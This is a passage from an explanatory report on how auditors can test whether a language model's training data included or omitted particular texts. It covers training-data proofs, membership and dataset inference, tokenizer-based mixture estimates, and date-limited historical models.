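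So far, the critics have the stronger practical argument. But their defences need the training log and checkpoints, which outside auditors rarely have, so they can't help someone who can only ask a chatbot questions. Even the proof of unforgeability covers only the step from one checkpoint to the next, and does not rule out a different route to the same final weights.

### The first proofs of training data

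If outputs and weights can't identify the corpus, a developer can keep evidence of it while training. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then ask for the result of a calculation on them. In principle, that calculation could count the documents that contain the word "Velmar". The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to prove every training step.

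In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation, called proof-of-training-data. The developer gives a trusted verifier the data, the code and a series of checkpoints. Because of the fading advantage described earlier, a model that trained on a batch of text just before checkpoint 7 should predict that text unusually well at checkpoint 7. If it doesn't, the verifier can rerun that part of the training.

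To make forging harder, the method also stops the developer from choosing the order of the data. A hash function turns any file into a short code that changes completely if one character changes. The developer combines the hashes of all the documents into a seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of training. Removing one document from the log changes the whole order, so the checkpoints no longer match the log. With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests use 1.3% as much compute as the original training run, not counting any reruns.

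The method could catch a developer who claimed to have used data that it had skipped. Choi and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, but the smallest amount they removed was 5% of a segment, or roughly 25 million tokens. Three pages on Velmar would be a few thousand tokens. They acknowledge that a verifier on a limited budget will almost certainly miss a change of a few documents, and that the method can't detect small secret additions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still listed verifying training data as an unsolved problem.

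### Training Witnesses

A more recent system keeps a record of every update. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, designed it mainly to let researchers check one another's results, but it also addresses whether a model trained on a given text. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the system records hashes of the starting weights and of the program that performs each update. It seals the program so that the developer can't slip in data by another route.
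2. At each update, it records a sketch of the weights before and after, along with hashes of the batch of text. To make the sketch, it multiplies the weights by a fixed random matrix, which gives a much smaller set of numbers, and then hashes the result.
3. It signs each entry and includes a hash of the previous one. Anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain from that point on.
4. After it has recorded an update, it decides at random whether to replay it. If it does, it runs the sealed program on the declared text and compares the outcome with the record. The developer can't know in advance which updates will face this check.
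5. At the end, a verifier makes a sketch of the finished model and looks for it in the chain, to confirm that the record belongs to that model.

The sketch saves the system from storing a full copy of the weights at every step. A cheat could in theory change the weights without changing the sketch, but only by altering many at once, which a random check of individual weights is more likely to catch.

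Liu and Sharma replayed 1% of training updates. On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, their system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. By comparison, they report that an earlier cryptographic method needs nearly a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. Their system caught almost every secret swap, addition or removal of training text at the amounts that matter for known poisoning attacks, in which someone plants harmful text in the data.

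Replaying a sample of training updates can miss secret training on a contested event, because the event may involve little text. If the system replays 1% of updates, each false update has at least a 99% chance of avoiding a replay. A developer who falsified 500 updates would have a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of avoiding every replay. One who secretly trained on three pages about Velmar, each in a separate update, would escape about 97% of the time. Replaying more updates would lower that figure but require more computation.

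The system offers two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the model trained on a text, and is meant to expose data that the developer did not declare. An exclusion query checks that the model did not train on a text, in case the developer falsely claims to have held it back. According to Liu and Sharma, detecting undeclared data requires only the record and the final weights, while detecting a false claim of exclusion also requires the training data. Someone who can use the model only through a company's interface can run neither check. An auditor with the training data could search it directly, but the record adds evidence that this is the data the developer really used.

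That evidence has limits. The fast version relies on a disguised program running on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't tamper with it. The record starts from the weights the developer supplied, so if those came from an older model, an exclusion query can't be used to check that model's training. The developer also has to run the system during training, so it can't be used on chatbots already built without it.

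### A text is not a subject

The queries match exact runs of tokens. The system hashes every fixed-length window of the training text, and the verifier looks for the same hashes in the document in question. If the window were 50 tokens long, a copy of the union's inquiry that differed at every 50th token would not match anywhere. A French translation, a forum summary or another chatbot's retelling would not match either. A model could therefore have learned everything in the inquiry even if a flawless proof showed that the inquiry itself was excluded from the training data.

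To show that a developer left out Velmar, an auditor would have to rule out every text that could have taught the model about it, including texts nobody has thought to check. Searching the full corpus for the town's name would come closer to showing this, but it would miss pages that referred only to "the dock shootings". *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* recommends that disclosure rules cover where the data came from and how the developer processed it, as well as which texts were in the raw dataset.

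A membership proof can show that the developer included the inquiry in the training data, but not that the model retained it. If the model then fails to answer, the auditor can rule out missing data but must still determine whether the model failed to retain the information or is withholding it.

Both kinds of query also need a text to start from. If the families' recollections of Velmar exist only on cassettes in a parish hall, an auditor cannot hash them until someone transcribes them, and has no reason to look for them without having heard of the shooting.

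## Statistical tests of whether a model has read a text

An auditor who has a copy of the union's inquiry into the Velmar shooting can run a statistical test of whether a model has read it, even without the developer's training records. Most of these tests need the model's token probabilities.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced this kind of test, called membership inference, for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. The researchers were worried about privacy, because appearing in a set of hospital discharge records, for example, reveals that someone was a patient. Authors and publishers have since become interested in using these tests to show that companies trained on their work.

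### From a threshold to a reference model

The simplest test averages the model's surprisal per token on a document and counts the document as a "member" of the training data if the average falls below a threshold. Training on a text lowers its surprisal, but some texts have low surprisal anyway. Suppose the police statement on Velmar consists of stock official phrases, and a model that never trained on it averages 2.1 bits per token. The same model trained on a docker's testimony, but the testimony is full of dialect and averages 3.4 bits. With a threshold of 2.5 bits, the test wrongly counts the police statement as a member and the testimony as a non-member.

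The Min-K% test reduces the influence of stock phrases on the score by averaging over only the least probable tokens, such as the bottom 20%. Another test compares the model's score with how small an ordinary compression program can make the text.

A stronger test compares the audited model with a second one, called a reference model, which ideally is similar but did not train on the document. If the reference model averages 3.6 bits on the testimony and 2.1 on the police statement, the audited model does better by 0.2 bits on the testimony and no better on the statement, which correctly suggests that it trained on the testimony. An auditor who suspects an omission can instead choose a reference model that probably did train on the document and check whether the audited model does worse.

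LiRA, the compute-intensive test mentioned earlier, uses many reference models, some trained on the document and some not. The auditor checks which group's scores are closer to the audited model's score.

### Why a non-detection says little

A test's true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of unseen documents it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both rates. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a stronger score than a randomly chosen unseen document. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

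Suppose a test has a true-positive rate of 4% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and an auditor applies it to 1,000 documents, half of which were in the training data ("members"). It flags 20 of the 500 members and 5 of the 500 others, so 80% of the flagged documents are members. But of the 975 documents it doesn't flag, 480 are members, or 49%. Each document had a 50% chance of being a member before the test, so a non-detection barely changes the estimate. If the test caught 80% of members at the same false-positive rate, only 17% of the unflagged documents would be members, and a non-detection would be useful evidence that a document wasn't in the training data.

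### Dates mistaken for membership

Published tests once appeared to do much better than this. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) lists several with reported AUCs of about 0.8. Those evaluations counted texts from before the model's training cutoff date as members of the training data and later texts as unseen.

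Some benchmarks for these tests compare older texts that a model was trained on with newer texts that it was not. In 2024, several teams showed that this confuses membership with age, because newer texts mention newer events and names. Debeshee Das and co-authors beat the best reported results on such benchmarks with simple classifiers that never used the model. Two other teams, led by Michael Duan and Matthieu Meeus, found that the tests often barely outperformed guessing when the two groups of texts were comparable.

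Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the error in *LLM Dataset Inference*. They took a benchmark that compared Wikipedia text from before 2023 with later Wikipedia text, and replaced the older group with Wikipedia text that the model's developers had held back from training. Neither group then contained any training text, but Min-K% still labelled the older group as training text with an AUC of 0.7. When they compared training text with held-back text from the same period, Min-K% had an AUC close to 0.5.

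### The best results so far

Either the tests were too crude, or large models retain too little about any one document. To find out which, Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on a much larger scale than before. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on samples of the C4 web corpus. The test beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models trained once on the amount of text usual for their size, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. It reached 0.797 for a smaller model that trained on the same data ten times. Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit for tests that use less computation in the same setting.

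They also found that a model can carry a detectable trace of a document without being able to reproduce it. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA ranked as the most likely members, 713 were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated its chance of producing the next 50 word for word. Even for the member that was easiest to reproduce, someone would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of success.

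*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most carefully controlled measurement. The team repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller relative of Olmo 3. They matched documents by source, length and difficulty into 7,814 pairs, and added one randomly chosen document from each pair to the training data. The Allen Institute had already released the model from the same run without these additions, so the team had an almost perfect reference model, which no real auditor would have.

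Training once on a document that was new to the model lowered the document's surprisal by about 0.03 bits per token on average. Surprisal fell more for the added document than for its partner in 85% of pairs. But the effect varied so much between documents that the test detected only 3.8% of training documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. Adjusting the score for the noise in each document raised this to 8.8%. Without a reference model, no test detected more than 1.6%.

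Repetition made detection much easier. For papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific articles, the true-positive rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, although the figures for repeated exposure rest on only about 100 pairs each. Detection also depended on the type of text. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange after one exposure. On average, 89% of the effect remained after post-training.

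So an outsider still can't reliably detect a long document that appeared once in a model's training data, but may be able to detect one that appeared eight times by using a very good reference model. These figures come from one small model, and Banaei and colleagues warn that larger models and longer training may give different results.

### Pooling evidence over many documents

An auditor can combine weak signals from many documents into a strong one. This approach, called dataset inference, tests whether a model trained on a collection. In the version Maini and colleagues designed, an author supplies a suspect set, such as passages from published books, and a comparable set that the model can't have trained on. The auditor splits both sets in half, computes 52 membership scores for each passage in the first halves, and fits a formula that weights the scores by how well they separate the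 two sets. The auditor then applies the formula to the second halves and checks whether the average difference between the sets is larger than chance would readily produce.

Maini and colleagues tried this test on Pythia, a family of models with public training data. With 1,000 passages from each set, the test detected the training text in all 20 parts of the corpus and raised no false alarms when both sets were unseen.

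Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs with their near-perfect reference model for an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier saved version of the same model, which is closer to what an outsider might have.

Both methods need comparable text that the model never trained on. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training on thousands of arXiv papers also lowered the surprisal of held-out arXiv papers, and this drop was larger than the additional drop for papers in the training data. When the team compared 13 of these held-out papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more documents doesn't remove this kind of error.

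Even texts by the same author may differ too much for a reliable comparison. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) randomly divided a blogger's posts into three sets and trained a model on the first. They used the third set as the unseen comparison, and dataset inference wrongly indicated that the model had also been trained on the second. This happened whether they took 5 or 25 passages from each post. Each post had its own topic and vocabulary, so the sets differed slightly even after random division.

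### Can historical writing meet the condition?

Historical collections make a fair comparison especially hard. A censor chooses which police files to open by their content, so the closed files differ systematically from the open ones. Newspapers from 1952 and 2026 differ in far more than whether a model was trained on them. Meeus and co-authors suggested comparing texts from just before and just after the end of a model's training data. But Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that this only works for texts published close to that date.

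Maini and colleagues propose using an author's unpublished drafts as the unseen set. Zhang and colleagues object that a finished text differs from its drafts, and that publishing it changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J.K. Rowling chose the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter would assign the published version a higher probability than one about Leo Osborne, even if it had never trained on the novels. The test would then wrongly indicate that it had. The same error could occur with a well-known memoir.

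Zhao and colleagues address this problem by generating the comparison text. They train a text generator on part of the suspect set, have it write new passages in the same style, and fit two classifiers to tell real passages from generated ones. One classifier uses only the text, while the other also uses the audited model's membership scores. If the classifier with the scores does clearly better, the audited model probably trained on the real passages. The method worked with few false alarms on collections ranging from blogs to Wikipedia. A generator might do worse on a few dozen wartime letters, because it would have little text to learn from and might introduce modern phrases.

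An archive that has not yet released its Velmar letters could arrange a better comparison by putting a random half online and keeping the other half offline for some years. The auditor should count each correspondent, not each passage, as one piece of evidence, because passages by the same person resemble one another. The test would work only on future models, and the archive would have to withhold half the letters from readers in the meantime.

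Dataset inference also usually needs token probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a version that doesn't need them, but this version can fail if the developer trained on less than half of the collection.

### Estimating the make-up of a corpus

An auditor may care more about how much of a corpus is in Wolof, or how much repeats the police version, than about any one document. Property inference, also called distribution inference, tries to estimate such features of a whole corpus. The usual method is to train many models on datasets that differ in the feature, then train a classifier to tell from a model which kind of dataset it was trained on. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this had worked on smaller systems but that nobody had studied it for the pretraining data of language models. To estimate the ratio of police to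 union accounts, an auditor would have to train many models, similar in other ways to the audited one, on corpora with known ratios.

Hayase and colleagues found a more accessible source of evidence in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build one by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this thousands of times. The order of the merges shows which pairs were most common in the sample. Many companies publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate costs, even when they keep the model closed.

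Suppose, with invented figures, that "th" makes up 25 of every thousand pairs in English and 3 in French, while "es" makes up 10 in English and 28 in French. A tokenizer built from a mixture of the two merged "es" before "th", so "es" must have been at least as common. If *a* is the English share of the mixture, then

10*a* + 28(1 − *a*) ≥ 25*a* + 3(1 − *a*)

which gives *a* ≤ 0.625. English made up at most 62.5% of the text. Each further merge adds more constraints of this kind, and a computer finds the shares that fit them best.

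The method estimates proportions of languages very accurately, with a typical error of about 0.015 percentage points on tokenizers that the team built from known mixtures of ten languages. The error was more than one percentage point for mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, which share most of their vocabulary. The error for languages also rose to nearly two points when the team estimated pair frequencies from Wikipedia for a tokenizer built on other web text. The team applied the method to commercial tokenizers and estimated that 39% of the training text for GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, compared with 3.2% for GPT-3.5's. It found essentially no Chinese, Arabic or Hindi in the training text for the tokenizer of Meta's first Llama model.

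A tokenizer's merges are far too coarse a signal to detect a missing event. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 0.1% of the text would be nearly six billion tokens, whereas three pages on Velmar are a few thousand. A police statement and a union inquiry in the same language would leave almost the same pattern of merges. At most, an auditor could learn that a language was rare, which would make it more plausible that the corpus omitted events recorded mainly in that language.

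Even that inference can fail, because the tokenizer may have been trained on different text from the model. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23.1% of the text used to train Llama's tokenizer, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model's training data. Some developers also reuse another organisation's tokenizer, and others, including Anthropic with Claude 3, have kept theirs secret.

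### Presence is easier to prove than absence

These tests, like a chatbot's replies, are poor evidence that a text was absent from the training data, because a test for a single document would usually miss it even if it was there.

Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary membership tests can't prove presence either, at least for commercial models. Measuring the false-positive rate requires versions of the model trained without the text, which only the company can make. They recommend other kinds of evidence. If a short prompt leads the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage word for word, chance can't plausibly explain the match. A publisher can also hide a random string, called a canary, in a web page. If the model assigns the canary a higher probability than 99 other strings generated the same way, the risk of a false alarm is 1%. Neither method can prove absence, because a model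 may fail to reproduce a text it trained on, and a filter may remove the canary but leave the text.

A membership test can also mistake one text for another. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often flagged items the model had not trained on but that closely resembled its training data. It concluded that such tests can identify a group of similar items but not which one the model trained on. This weakens a copyright claim more than an audit of omission, because a model trained on a near copy of the union's inquiry was still shown the union's account. But if the inquiry resembled the training data only in style, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model had trained on that account.

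The developer may then dispute a correct result. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes a way to do this with a forged training log, which is offered as evidence that the model could have come from the same data without the disputed item. For small image classifiers, the method produced acceptable rebuttals for at least 98.8% of the training images in one dataset and 87.8% in another. It failed for outliers. If that result carries over to text, a developer might find it harder to deny training on an unusual memoir than on a routine news report. Suliman and colleagues showed that a verifier can usually detect such forgeries. Even a successful rebuttal would show only that the model could have been produced without the document, not that the document was missing from the training data.

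A pooled test offers better evidence of absence. If it has an 80% chance of detecting a collection the model trained on and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a negative result lowers the probability that the model trained on the collection from 50% to about 17%. This applies only to the collection as a whole, because a model that trained on just a few of the letters might also test negative.

### A memoir and a censored archive

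Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model was trained on a memoir by a survivor of Thiaroye. If many websites reproduced long passages, the repetition could make the memoir detectable, although reviews and quotations could produce a positive result even if the memoir itself was not in the corpus. If the memoir existed online only as a single scan, the test would probably miss it even if the corpus included it. The tests are therefore weakest for obscure texts, which a corpus is also most likely to lack.

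The test result also depends on which copy of the text the auditor uses. When Banaei and colleagues added papers to the training data in one text format and tested the model with versions extracted from PDFs, the effect was only about 35% as large. A carefully typed copy of the memoir could differ at least as much from an error-filled scan.

Suppose a government put its police files online and later deleted those about Velmar, but a historian kept copies. An auditor could use a pooled test to compare the deleted files with similar ones that had never been online. The test might show that a model had trained on the deleted files, which would mean that a crawler had collected them before they were removed. A negative result would not show that censorship caused the gap, since the crawler might have missed the site or a quality filter might have removed the scans. If the result was positive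 but the chatbot's answers still denied any knowledge of Velmar, the auditor would have reason to suspect withheld knowledge. However, a test based on surprisal can also detect familiar wording in a model that can't recount the event.

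## Models built with known gaps in their history

When a test suggests that a text was missing from a chatbot's training data, an auditor usually can't check the result, because the company keeps the data secret. Auditors can check the method on date-limited models, which developers train only on text from before a chosen year. A model whose training text ends in 1913, for example, should have no information about the First World War. A method that can't detect a gap that large is unlikely to detect that texts about a single massacre are missing.

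Nobody trained these models to avoid discussing later events, so their failure to describe the war can't be due to withheld knowledge. They can therefore be used to test whether a method detects absent information, but not whether it can distinguish absent from withheld information.

Researchers built most of these models for other purposes. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth point out that a model trained on modern text is a poor guide to how people in 1938 saw the future, because its training on later events can't be undone. They therefore built Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cutoffs. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training Talkie-1930 on English books, newspapers, patents and case law. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present TypewriterLM in *A Language Model from 1913*. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model on classical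 Chinese, and Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained several on Polish. The cutoffs for Ranke-4B in this table come from a summary of the project on daily.dev.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | end of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
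| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters | 1840 |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest version) | 349 million | 3.1 billion words | 1918 |

A cutoff date excludes later texts from a corpus, but doesn't guarantee that the corpus covers everything that happened before it. Books from Harvard's library make up almost 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus, and a single institution digitised about four-fifths of the text in Kocur's, so either corpus could be missing an event from 1850.

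### Dating a model from its surprisal

The usual way to look for a cutoff goes back to *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024). They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well various models predicted each version using perplexity, which rises and falls with average surprisal. They called the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff.

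For three models trained on a public corpus called the Pile, the lowest point was March 2020, the same date as the Wikipedia copy that the Pile includes three times. RedPajama was trained on data that included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from older versions, mostly picked up by web crawls. The makers of another corpus had removed every page from Wikipedia's own site, but copies from other sites remained.

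The method needs many documents. Cheng and colleagues got the same estimated cutoffs with 100 pages per month as with 5,000, but the estimates became less consistent with 50. The three pages on Velmar in the earlier example would be far too few.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applied the perplexity measure to five more models. It also asked some models about 18 recurring facts, whose correct answers change over time, and found that the same model's answers could point to different years.

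### What a known gap looks like in the answers

Kocur's largest model gave wrong dates for events missing from its corpus. Asked to complete a sentence about when the Berlin Wall fell, it gave 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, as if the EU were a union of royal houses. For the 1944 Warsaw Uprising, it gave 1830–31, the date of an earlier uprising in the city.

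The Warsaw answer would be the hardest for an auditor to interpret. The corpus had nothing about the later uprising, but the answer reads as if the model had some information about both and confused them, which would suggest scarce coverage. An auditor could miss a gap about a contested event in the same way, for example if a chatbot answered a question about the Velmar shooting with details of an older, better-documented strike in the port.

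Surprisal revealed some of the missing history. Kocur compared 14 terms from after 1918 with 14 from before, each in its own sentence. The model's surprisal was about 3.1 bits per byte higher for the later terms (a byte is roughly one letter). Two modern Polish models showed no such gap. The result was nearly the same with 14 other modern terms, such as "penicillin" and "radar", that Kocur had not used when filtering the corpus.

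But the results depended heavily on the words in each name. "NKWD", the Polish abbreviation for Stalin's secret police, had a surprisal of 8.17 bits per byte, while the Polish for "Second World War" had only 0.73, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900. Many contested events also have names made of ordinary words, such as "the dock shootings", so a low surprisal for the name wouldn't show that the model had any information about the event.

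Longer descriptions help, but not enough to judge a single event. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on classical Chinese and gave it 92 descriptions of real historical events and 92 of invented ones. On average, the invented events had 2.39 times the perplexity of the real ones, but perplexity varied so much within each group that the groups overlapped. If perplexity followed a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen invented event would have a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen real one only about 77% of the time. In one small comparison, a real event from the Tang dynasty had a higher perplexity than an invented one.

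Nothing in the model's text signaled this. When the prompt described a Han dynasty envoy presenting the emperor with the art of flight, one continuation began with the emperor greatly pleased. The model expressed ignorance in 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of its answers to familiar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to classical writers, who professed ignorance out of politeness before giving a detailed answer. They argue that a model needs further training to admit ignorance when it lacks information. If they are right, a chatbot's "I don't know" partly reflects how its developer trained it to respond.

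Asking a model about its own cutoff works no better. A historian asked Talkie 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860, according to *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*. The historian suggests that post-training on etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides gave the chatbot a Victorian manner, although the underlying model has plenty of information about the 1920s.

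### Two tests on 2,344 events

In June 2026, Luo and colleagues published HISTORY-EVENT, a larger test containing 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines.

The surprisal test puts each event's description and year into a standard sentence and measures the model's surprisal in bits per byte. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 for events up to its 1913 cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Surprisal also rose around the cutoffs of other date-limited models, starting slightly before them, but stayed fairly flat across the centuries for Llama 3.1, a modern model. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise when they tested Talkie on nearly 5,000 events from a New York Times feature, but the rise was most pronounced for the 1950s and 1960s, well after Talkie's 1930 cutoff.

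The size of the rise in surprisal is a poor guide to the size of the gap. Of the date-limited models that Luo and colleagues tested, the one with the earliest cutoff, 1875, had the smallest rise, at 19%. Its surprisal for events before the cutoff was also among the highest. A weak model may show little difference because it predicts all the descriptions badly.

For the recall test, Luo and colleagues asked each model to explain an event and give its year. They dropped events whose descriptions contained a year and events that a modern Gemini model couldn't answer correctly about, which left 1,744. Gemini then graded the answers. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question.

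The best version of TypewriterLM met this standard for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. Talkie's chat version managed 34.5% and, to one decimal place, 0.0%. These results can replace some of the invented percentages in the earlier example of a likelihood ratio, if one assumes that the corpora covered the earlier events:

- TypewriterLM failed on 99.9% of events after the cutoff and 93.8% of those before it, so one failure has a likelihood ratio of 99.9/93.8, or about 1.07, in favour of absence.
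- Talkie failed on almost 100% and 65.5%, which gives a ratio of about 1.5.

A failure to recall one event is therefore almost no evidence that the event was missing from TypewriterLM's training data, and weak evidence in Talkie's case. An auditor who suspects that a whole period is missing can combine failures on many events into stronger evidence, but this doesn't help an auditor who suspects that only one event is missing.

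A correct answer is much more informative, and the recall test exposed leaks that the surprisal curves didn't. TypewriterLM correctly gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. Luo and colleagues found a likely source in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The library data sometimes dated volumes by the year their series began, so later ones passed the date filter. An earlier version of the model could also describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that began in 1789. The team couldn't trace a third leak, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

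Talkie also picked up some information from after its cutoff. Levine and colleagues had used a program to filter out documents with anachronisms, but it missed some. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office more than two years after the cutoff, and listed New Deal laws. Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one part of their report and to an earlier, smaller version in another. They also say the larger model has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

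Ranke-4B's developers try to prevent such mistakes by dropping documents with doubtful dates and using the latest date when several are possible, according to an online exchange between vintermann and DGoettlich (2025). This would catch a misdated series only if the catalogue also listed a later date.

### Relative surprisal in Lüshi-1840

Liu's study, from October 2026, tests most closely whether surprisal can locate missing records. It uses classical Chinese, and even building the gap was difficult because the open collections of old books don't say when the books were written. Liu first tried dating each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. The program matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus had very little text from after 1644, when the Qing dynasty took Beijing, but it contained scattered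 twentieth-century material.

For the second attempt, Liu had a language model sort most of the books by title, category, length and opening characters. Further rules removed late books, late paragraphs and duplicates, which left 12,262 books. Liu then searched for signs of later text that the rules had not used, and found at least four books that seem to date from after 1840, several prefaces from the 1840s and, in one medical classic, 2,741 notes by an editor working in 1924.

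Liu tested the model on the annals in the *Qingshi gao*, a draft history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927. The annals go year by year from 1645 to 1911, so a single work covers both sides of the cutoff. The corpus did not contain this history, but it contained many of the older records it was based on.

A passage about 1890 may be harder to predict than one about 1790 for any model, perhaps because it has more unusual names. Liu allowed for this by dividing the model's surprisal by that of a modern model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, on the same passages:

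relative surprisal = Lüshi-1840's bits per character / Qwen's bits per character

For events after 1840, Lüshi-1840 needed 6.11 bits per character and Qwen needed 4.60, which gives a relative surprisal of 1.326 before rounding. For events up to 1820, relative surprisal was 0.958, so Lüshi-1840 predicted these passages slightly better than a model about seven times its size. Dividing the later figure by the earlier one gives

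1.326 / 0.958 = 1.384

Relative to Qwen, Lüshi-1840's surprisal was about 1.38 times as high for the later events (95% interval 1.33 to 1.44). The ratio barely changed when Liu used four other modern models as the reference. When Liu put modern general models in Lüshi-1840's place, their ratios were between 0.99 and 1.01.

Relative surprisal began to rise before 1840. It was 0.95 for the 1790s, 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.31 for the 1850s. Most of the corpus's Qing material is court chronicles, which stop at 1820 because officials did not compile the next reign's chronicle until 1856. The test detected the point where the records ran out, about twenty years before Liu's intended cutoff.

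### Adding and removing court records

The comparison with Qwen can't show that missing records caused the rise, because the two models differ in almost every way. Liu therefore trained three smaller models of the same design, each with 294 million parameters. One used only books from before the Qing dynasty, and another used the Lüshi-1840 corpus. The third used that corpus plus 34.3 million characters of later text, an increase of 2.7%. The added text was the court records of the last five Qing reigns and 113 books written between 1841 and 1911.

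The model without the additions had a ratio of 1.326 between later and earlier events. Adding the later text lowered the ratio to 1.159, removing about half of the excess over 1. The larger model's corresponding ratio is 1.384, and its relative surprisal after 1840 is also 1.326 by coincidence.

Liu also compared these two models directly, without Qwen. Their surprisal differed by no more than 2% in every decade from the 1360s to the 1810s. The added records begin in the 1820s, and the model trained without them had 7% higher surprisal for that decade, 9% higher for the 1830s and 10% to 20% higher from the 1840s on. Liu then trained the model without the added records a second time. The two runs differed by no more than 3% in every decade, so chance differences in training probably don't explain the result.

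The most useful evidence for audits of contested history came from an earlier version of the enlarged corpus. Liu had accidentally left out the court records of two reigns, covering 1821 to 1861, but kept those of later reigns. For the 1820s to 1850s, the model trained on this version had 5% to 10% higher surprisal than the model trained on the complete version. For every other decade, its surprisal was between 3% lower and 1% higher.

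A date cutoff removes everything after a certain year, so surprisal may rise partly because later passages contain new institutions, technologies and phrases. The accidental gap had records before and after it, and surprisal still rose in the missing decades and then fell back, even though the missing records made up less than 2% of the corpus. A government that removed the records of certain years from the web could leave a similar gap.

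The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the gap, because Liu had also redrawn the sample of books for the accidental version. Liu also trained each model only once. Repeating the experiment deliberately, with several gaps in different decades, would give stronger evidence.

### Where the tests fail

Relative surprisal partly measures how much wording the training data shares with the test text. Liu measured the share of six-character sequences in the annals that also appeared in the training text. It was 17% for events up to 1820, 9% for the 1840s and 2% to 4% for later decades. A model can predict a passage well because it has information about the event, or because it trained on the chronicle that the passage copies. Familiarity with the style also matters. For events after 1840, the model trained only on pre-Qing books had surprisal 17% higher than the smaller model trained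 on the Lüshi-1840 corpus, although neither corpus was meant to cover those years.

The shape of a curve doesn't establish a model's cutoff either. The relative surprisal of Liu's failed first model jumped at 1644, where its corpus in effect ended. But Liu took events before that year from a history of the Ming dynasty and events after it from the Qing annals. The Qing annals also have entries for 1616 to 1643, and the failed model already had high surprisal on those. The jump therefore came from the change of book or of the book's sources, and an auditor who saw only the curve would have inferred the right date from a jump that the cutoff didn't cause.

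SikuGPT2 was trained first on modern Chinese and then on an eighteenth-century imperial library. Its curve began to rise in the 1820s, much like that of Lüshi-1840, although the two models had very different training histories.

Surprisal can rise somewhat on later events even without a gap in the training data. Liu tested an older model whose training collection included the Qing annals. It had the lowest surprisal of all the models on the annals, but its ratio of surprisal between later and earlier events was still 1.09 relative to Qwen.

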